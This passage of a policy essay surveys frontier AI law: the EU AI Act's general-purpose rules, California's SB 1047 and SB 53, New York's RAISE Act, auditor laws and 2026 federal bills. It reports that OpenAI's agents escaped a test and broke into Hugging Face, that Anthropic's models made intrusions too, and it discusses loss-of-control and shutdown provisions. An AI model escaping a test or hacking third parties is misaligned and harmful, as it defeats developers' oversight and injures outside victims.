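Organised opposition was weak, and some of the platforms that would have to comply supported the bill. Most of the objections came from advocates of free expression, who were defending a principle and faced no large costs. AI developers had little reason to resist because the Act did not regulate their models. A bill that restricted the release of image models would have given them a reason, and it would have had to distinguish nudify tools from software that artists and advertisers use every day.

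## Frontier AI laws passed without a catastrophe: the EU, California, New York and Illinois

The TAKE IT DOWN Act responded to harm to particular people. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, although no model had yet caused a disaster. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. California went from a vetoed bill to a law in force in only fifteen months, but the law left out the provisions that could have stopped a model's release.

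### How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft classified AI systems by their use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and placed heavy obligations on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A language model that could both screen job applicants and write malicious code did not clearly fit this scheme, because its developer had not chosen a use for it.

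OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 only partly explains the change, though popular accounts credit it. National governments had been discussing general-purpose systems since late 2021. They agreed on a common position six days after the release, but their text left most of the duties for the Commission to work out later. The European Parliament wrote specific duties for developers into its own version in June 2023, after its members had all had the chance to try a chatbot.

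In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that binding rules would hold back European developers, and they proposed codes of conduct instead. The negotiators compromised in December on light duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, which could do harm on a large scale. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for these models then arrived in stages:

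- **2 August 2025:** the duties began to apply to new models.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.
- **2 August 2027:** models already on the market before August 2025 must comply.

If the EU had passed its 2021 draft AI law quickly, the law would have contained almost nothing about the models that now cause the most concern. This is a point in favour of slow legislation.

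### The European threshold and the duties above it

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers can estimate the figure before they start, with a common approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 400 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is well over the European threshold but only about a third of the American ones.

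A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the machines that store them from intruders.

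Open-weight developers get a limited exemption. They need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and they publish the weights with basic information about them. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

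Even so, no provision forbids developers from publishing the weights of a powerful model. A developer must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Commission may disagree only after the weights are public. The rules also place few duties on people who download the weights. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

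### Securing weights, and enforcement so far

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories promise to name the attackers they intend to keep out, including insiders and criminal groups, and to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. If somebody steals the weights, the developer has five days to report it. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but open-weight models catch up so quickly that a company could be free of its obligation to guard a model within a few months of releasing it.

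The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules in its first months with the power, but that is too short a time to tell whether it is being lenient or careful.

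The 2026 amendment that banned tools for making intimate images also postponed the Act's high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Duties for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The general-purpose rules kept their dates, so the high-risk duties that the Commission proposed in 2021 will bind companies later than the general-purpose rules that negotiators added near the end.

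### SB 1047 and the veto

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. This resembled the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medicines, except that the developer would have made the first judgement about safety. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), this requirement applied to models they directly controlled, so it would not have extended to copies that other people had downloaded.

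The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, Wiener argued that legislators habitually wait for a technology to do harm and then regret waiting. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thought the bill would stifle innovation and endanger California's position in the industry.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected to selecting models by their cost and computing power. He thought this could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used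 in a high-risk setting.

The bill covered too little if small models can be equally dangerous, and too much if large ones mostly do harmless work. Testing each model's abilities could in principle address both objections, but in 2024 there was no agreed test to put in a statute. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and on the day of the veto he announced that experts would help the state find an approach.

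### What SB 53 kept

In June 2025 the experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which developers design and disclose their own safety practices and others check the claims. It did not endorse a particular bill. Wiener already had a modest bill before the legislature, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing centre. After the report he added rules for frontier developers.

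Wiener accepted further cuts to the bill before it reached the governor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the changes he made to satisfy opponents. They included dropping the independent audits due to start in 2030, removing whistleblower protection for contractors, and lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, still opposed it.

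Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations |
| Extra test for the heaviest duties | None | Revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous releases | Forbidden | Allowed, with a published report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No duty |
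| Outside audits | Every year | No duty |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, gives the exact definitions. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's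 control.

Large developers must write, publish and follow a plan for managing these risks. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. This is unusual, because most AI rules start to apply when a model is released. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks these rules, including its own plan, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue test.

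### When a theft of weights counts

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their plans how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by outsiders or their own staff. The statute sets no minimum security standard. Since developers must follow their plans, a company that promises little can comply more easily than one that promises a lot.

The duty to report a theft is even narrower. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best hacking model in the world, the developer would generally have no duty under this provision to tell California until somebody was hurt. By then, the copies could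 be anywhere. The European code's five-day deadline runs from the breach itself.

An earlier version of SB 53 was broader. According to the committee's analysis, Wiener limited several kinds of incident to those that had caused actual harm. The statute's whistleblower section still uses a wider definition, which includes thefts that damage property, but this affects which employees the law protects, not what the company must report.

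The law also treats the theft of weights differently from their release. SB 53 counts publishing weights as deployment, so a developer must publish a transparency report with them. Once the weights are public, the duty to secure them no longer serves a purpose.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53, and the 2026 amendments removed the ban. New York's own additions include a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The law takes effect on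 1 January 2027.

Illinois has followed with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, describes the Illinois and New York frameworks as inspired by that law.

California returned to the subject of audits in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* has a misleading title, because neither law requires anybody to undergo an audit. As Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, they regulate the people who carry one out:

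- **AB 1405** creates a compulsory register. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without being on it. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for ten years.
- **SB 813** creates a voluntary, higher grade of auditor, the "independent verification organization". If somebody sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that it had such an audit is relevant to the case but does not decide it.

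Nine days after signing them, California Governor Newsom brought the preparations forward with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria for the higher grade and until December 2027 to open the register.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that California would create separate standards while national and international ones were still developing. The association has a point about cost, but building the auditing profession first is sensible because an audit requirement is hard to introduce quickly without qualified auditors. Auditors' independence will be harder to secure than their qualifications. Rif Saurous, who works for the testing organisation METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure"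 to stay on good terms with the laboratories that choose them.

### The objection to compute thresholds

The case against training compute thresholds has strengthened since Newsom's veto. No released Chinese model had reached SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations by October 2026, so the law did not cover any of them, not even GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model for hacking. The European threshold is a tenth of that and would cover the largest Chinese model.

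Developers also learn to get more from the same amount of training compute, so a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of danger over time. A legislature could lower the threshold, but the law would then cover many models with no dangerous capabilities. The same threshold can be too high to cover a specialised hacking model and low enough to cover general models that pose little danger.

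Defenders can reply that a compute threshold is only an easy way to decide which developers to examine. A developer knows before training whether it will exceed it, and an outsider can roughly check the claim from the number of chips and how long they ran. The alternative, which OpenAI urged Congress to adopt in September, is to define models by what they can do. Someone must then test a model to learn whether the law applies to it, and a developer that tests carelessly may miss capabilities that would bring the model under the law.

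The EU's threshold is better designed because it creates only a presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models and change the number. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust who was covered, but that power was cut.

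### Early laws with little power to stop a model

| Date | EU general-purpose rules | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability shown | Late 2022, for general ability; the gravest dangers were still predictions | By October 2023, when Biden's order described the danger | By October 2023 |
| Triggering incident | None; ChatGPT's release raised the issue | None | None |
| Enactment | 13 June 2024 | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, amended in 2026 |
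| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| First enforceable duty | 2 August 2026 for Commission fines | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Legislators passed these laws without waiting for deaths, but the time from a described danger to an enforceable duty was not especially short. The EU took three years and eight months from ChatGPT's release and more than five years from its own proposal. The second period is slightly longer than the American drug bill of 1933 took to become law. California took a little over two years from Biden's order.

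These laws are also early in a weaker sense, because they mostly require developers to provide information. The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act let a regulator keep a drug off the market. California's SB 53 gives no official that power over a model, and New York removed its ban on dangerous releases before the law took effect. Only the EU can order a model's withdrawal, and such an order would come too late for weights that had already been released openly.

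The Carnegie report calls the choice between acting too early and too late an "evidence dilemma", and defends SB 53 because the law makes companies produce evidence for later laws. In the earlier calculation, such a law raises *g*, the benefit of waiting, because the legislature learns more while it waits. It reduces *h*, the monthly harm, only if publicity makes developers more careful.

Some of the report's contributors were assessing an approach they had helped design. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, both worked on the 2025 expert report. Still, Ziosi and the other writers concede that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The state also has to decide how detailed safety plans should be and how officials should sort the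 reports they receive.

Critics doubt that the evidence will be good enough. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough."

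Events in the summer of 2026 supported the critics. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody was physically hurt, so most of SB 53's categories of incident did not apply. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In a September order, Newsom asked officials to consider a definition that would include such losses of control, which suggests that he doubted the existing one did. Developers also have to report an incident only once they discover it, and according to the order, some of the hacking had gone undetected for months.

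In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' intrusions. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the claims rest on public nuisance and unfair competition law, which are much older than frontier AI laws. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had met the same problem and that the suit singled it out. The case somewhat supports Dickinson's view that general law can deal with new technology, although it began four months after the intrusion became public.

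Two days after that suit, Newsom published recommendations for a much stronger law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident and that contractors would gain whistleblower protection. Drafts of SB 53 had included outside audits, broader incident reports and protection for contractors until the opponents got them removed fourteen months earlier.

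Officials could also order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. This would give California a power close to the one Newsom kept out of the law when he vetoed SB 1047. In an emergency it would be stronger, because SB 1047 mainly required developers to be able to shut down their models.

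None of these proposals is binding. Legislators could introduce bills starting on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign one. Congress could also preempt whatever California passes.

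## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the response in Washington

AI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models at the end of July. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

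By early December members of Congress had written at least half a dozen bills on frontier AI and passed none of them. The commitments the White House had obtained from developers were voluntary.

### Promises and deadlines

On 2 June, before the intrusion, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a review framework under which developers can show the government a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance, so developers can skip the review without breaking any rule.

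On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary but leaves room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Gizmodo reported that in October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force.

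The Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The deadline appears to rest on the accord, so a company that missed it would be breaking a promise rather than a law. It also falls about a year before California has to open its register of AI auditors, so companies will choose their auditors without it.

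| Date in 2026 | Measure | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Order creating the federal review | No |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act introduced | Only if enacted |
| 29 September | White House Accord | No |
| 4 October | Head of the Super Intelligence Force named | No |
| 10 November | American AI Security Act introduced | Only if enacted |
| 2 and 3 December | SAFE AI Act draft and MONITOR Act published | Only if enacted |
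| 31 December | Deadline for hiring outside auditors | Apparently not |

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members then formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to look into the causes of such incidents. Unlike a caucus, congressional committees can force a company to answer by issuing subpoenas, and Democrats have promised to issue many after they take control of both chambers in January.

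### Whether release already needs approval

Hashim and colleagues wrote in a parenthetical remark on 4 December that a bill requiring government approval before a model's release would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. As a description of the law, this conflicts with the June order. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, was still urging Congress on 17 November to make the reviews compulsory, which suggests they were still voluntary.

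The claim is more plausible as a description of how companies behave. After the Commerce Department's licence order to Anthropic in June, any large American developer has good reason to get officials' agreement before a release. But courts might not uphold another such order, officials can relax the pressure whenever they like, and the pressure has little effect on a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights. Release therefore needs approval only in the sense that a large American company would take a serious risk by going ahead without it.

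### The FRONTIER Act

House members introduced two bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, was already well advanced, as Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a 269-page forerunner on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a statement released by Trahan's office when the bill came out, co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited that week's news of an AI system breaking out of its developer's test.

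Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties depend on a company's finances over the previous three years:

- **Large developers**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must publish and follow a safety plan and undergo an audit every year.
- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also pay a licensed private organisation to assess them continuously.

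A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the assessors. The assessors would have to judge whether a company has reduced its models' catastrophic risks enough for the expected benefits to outweigh them. There is no agreed way to measure either the risks or the benefits, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The possible harm would have to reach the same scale as in California's SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

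These provisions include most of the safeguards that Mark and Scher recommended for a licensing scheme. The main exception is that courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could then no longer send a letter like the one to Anthropic on those grounds.

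### Rival bills

Trahan published an outline of a stronger FRONTIER Act on 19 November, without Obernolte's agreement. It would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. On 2 December, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Anthropic had been circulating a draft of its own since October.

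All of them would put the Commerce Department in charge, but they differ in what it could do:

| Bill | Who examines the models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Licensed private organisations | Emergency order | Displaced on the same subjects |
| FRONTIER, November outline | Licensed private organisations | Emergency order | Kept |
| SAFE AI | Government staff inside the companies | Refusing release, or emergency order | Kept |
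| MONITOR | Licensed private organisations | Withholding approval for release | Kept |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce | Court order at Commerce's request | Some displaced |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest bill, partly because it is the first to deal directly with the pace of development. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. These powers would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research.

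Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model before releasing it, and generally to follow the agency's recommendations. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the same total of 60 days in 1938, and later found that too short.

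The starting dates also differ. FRONTIER's July text gives large developers a year from enactment to publish their plans and arrange their first audit. Under SAFE AI, the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, so they would probably match anything a closed model could do at enactment more than a year before SAFE AI's main duties began.

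### How the bills treat weights

FRONTIER's July text would improve on California's law in one respect. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of them, as a critical safety incident, whether or not anybody is hurt. They would also have to explain in their plans how they protect unpublished weights.

It would not forbid publishing model weights. An emergency order can apply to particular "channels of access", so the secretary could apparently ban the release of a model's weights and still allow hosted access. But a developer could wait until release to publish its required transparency report, so officials might learn of the danger only on the day the weights became public. Assessors must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers would have assessors.

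An order also covers models made by fine-tuning the restricted model or merging it with another. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights before the order and works alone. SAFE AI, MONITOR and the American AI Security Act fit open weights better, because under them the government decides before the weights are released.

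FRONTIER would also miss the Chinese models that currently lead in open weights, because none of those released by October had reached 10^26 operations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, which rules out lowering them to cover these models. Gottheimer has a separate bill that would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices. It would protect federal offices from whatever the models might contain, but would do nothing about criminals who use them.

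### Whether the bills would have covered the intrusion

The second bill of 23 July, the AI Kill Switch Act, is the one most closely linked to the Hugging Face attack, though it might not have applied to it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules. After an incident, it could order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day.

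Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies a gap in the bill's coverage. The bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and the model was unreleased. Excluding tests is sensible when attacks stay inside a laboratory, since testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, but the sponsors could easily have limited the exclusion to those attacks. The shutdown duty would also achieve little for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

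FRONTIER would probably have required OpenAI to report the intrusion, because "loss of control" of a model is an incident even if no one is injured. Its emergency power also covers a company's internal use of a model, but to use that power, the secretary would have needed to find that the agents threatened mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, which is much harder to show for a break-in at one software company.

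SAFE AI would address the gap in intrusion law most directly, by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A victim would not need to prove that any human intended the break-in. Gottheimer and Lawler's other proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, cites the Hugging Face attack too. But according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would only have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidelines for tracking and controlling agents.

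### Anthropic's draft and the advantage of incumbents

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk on the same scale as in FRONTIER. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic had lost two products in June to a letter from one official, and its draft would have prevented officials from doing the same again on safety grounds.

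Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was weaker than FRONTIER, might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release, and was a victory for the company's business interests. Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable protection against arbitrary orders, but the government would have to gather evidence and win a hearing when the danger was by definition close. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined tougher measures. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they included independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build its successor.

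When a company helps write its own regulation, people may suspect that the rules will burden its smaller rivals, a concern familiar from Dickinson. The thresholds in these bills weaken that objection. A start-up that spends $20 million a year on AI would have almost no obligations under FRONTIER, while Anthropic and OpenAI would pay for audits and assessors. The objection is stronger against preemption, because a weak federal law that displaces stricter state laws would mostly relieve the companies those state laws cover. It also applies somewhat to licensing, because established companies could spread the cost of an approval team over billions of dollars in revenue, and officials might well model their safety standards on what those companies already do.

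### Why no bill had passed

Part of the explanation is that little time had passed. Early December was less than five months after OpenAI's disclosure, and Congress had needed eight months in 1938 with a bill already before it. The congressional calendar further reduced the time available to legislate. In mid-September, the House had one working week left before it recessed until after the November election, and every pending bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

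Committee jurisdiction took up some of the remaining time. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its drafters split it up, and the Science Committee approved 11 of the pieces in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions became FRONTIER, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Kill Switch Act went to Homeland Security. A special AI panel could bring these issues under one committee, but Lau and colleagues report that some of the Democrats about to lead committees have lobbied against one to protect their own authority.

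Federal preemption of state AI laws divided people who otherwise agreed that AI needed rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel on 1 December that conflicting state laws are especially expensive for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected on the same panel to blocking state laws for three years, as the June draft would have done. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A Senate draft from September would also have overridden state laws, but in exchange it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

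By December the leading bills had moved towards Fiefia's position. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling". That approach should make it easier for states with their own laws to support a federal one. But fewer Republicans may vote for it, since Obernolte had not endorsed Trahan's revision, and companies lose the single national standard that was their main reason to want a statute.

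Trump's opposition is probably the largest obstacle. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and said strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Trump can veto a bill, and his opposition gives Republicans in Congress a reason not to spend time on one.

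Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November election, but the presidency did not change hands. More than half of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, and Lieu will be part of the House leadership. They will still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat votes in favour.

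The result may also have reduced the chance of a law in December. Lieu wanted to pass his bill before the old Congress ended, but Democrats who expect to write a stronger bill in January have less reason to accept a compromise now. The 60-vote rule alone does not explain the failure, because on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and data centres' electricity costs. Senators from both parties hear from constituents about electricity bills, but the risk of a rogue agent does not add to households' monthly expenses.

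The annual defence bill offers another route, because Congress reliably passes one and members attach other measures to it. The additions under discussion at the start of December concerned chips rather than models. After allegations that a Singapore company had helped supply restricted Nvidia chips to China, Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding export restrictions. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. It would give Commerce's November rule on remote access a firmer basis in statute, but would not require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

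## What the law in force covers: one model followed from training to misuse

None of the federal bills on frontier AI had become law by December 2026. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, but very few apply to dangerous capabilities.

Suppose a company in California with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the state's threshold and thirty times the EU's. The finished model is very good at exploiting software flaws and gives expert-level advice on virology.

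### Training and internal use

The company needs nobody's permission to train the model. SB 53 applies from the start of training and requires the company to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but the law prescribes no particular standards, according to a California Legislature analysis. No American law limits how good the model may become at hacking or biology.

If the company plans to offer the model in the EU, it must also notify the European Commission and test the model for systemic risks. A company that uses its model only in California, and not in anything it sells to Europeans, generally has no such duties.

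Staff might use the model for months before the public hears of it. California's emergency services office would receive summaries of the risks of this internal use, but it could not order the company to stop. The company can also give outside testers access without publishing a report, because the definition of "deploy" in the AGORA text excludes access mainly for development or evaluation. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computers during a test, intrusion law probably does not apply to the company unless a human intended the access.

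### Theft of the weights

Now suppose that an employee copies the weights to a personal account and leaves for a rival. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 expressly covers copying and downloading, so it does not matter that the company still has the original file. Prosecutors must first prove that the weights were a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep them secret, and they must be valuable because others do not have them. Unpublished frontier weights would almost certainly qualify. There are two possible charges:

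- **Theft of trade secrets, 18 U.S.C. 1832.** The thief intends to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intends or knows that this will injure the owner. The maximum sentence is 10 years per count.
- **Economic espionage, 18 U.S.C. 1831.** The thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent that it controls. The maximum is 15 years per count.

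The closest precedent is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who secretly worked with two Chinese companies. According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account from May 2022. The secrets concerned the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers, so the case did not decide whether weights are a trade secret. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in August but threw out the espionage convictions.

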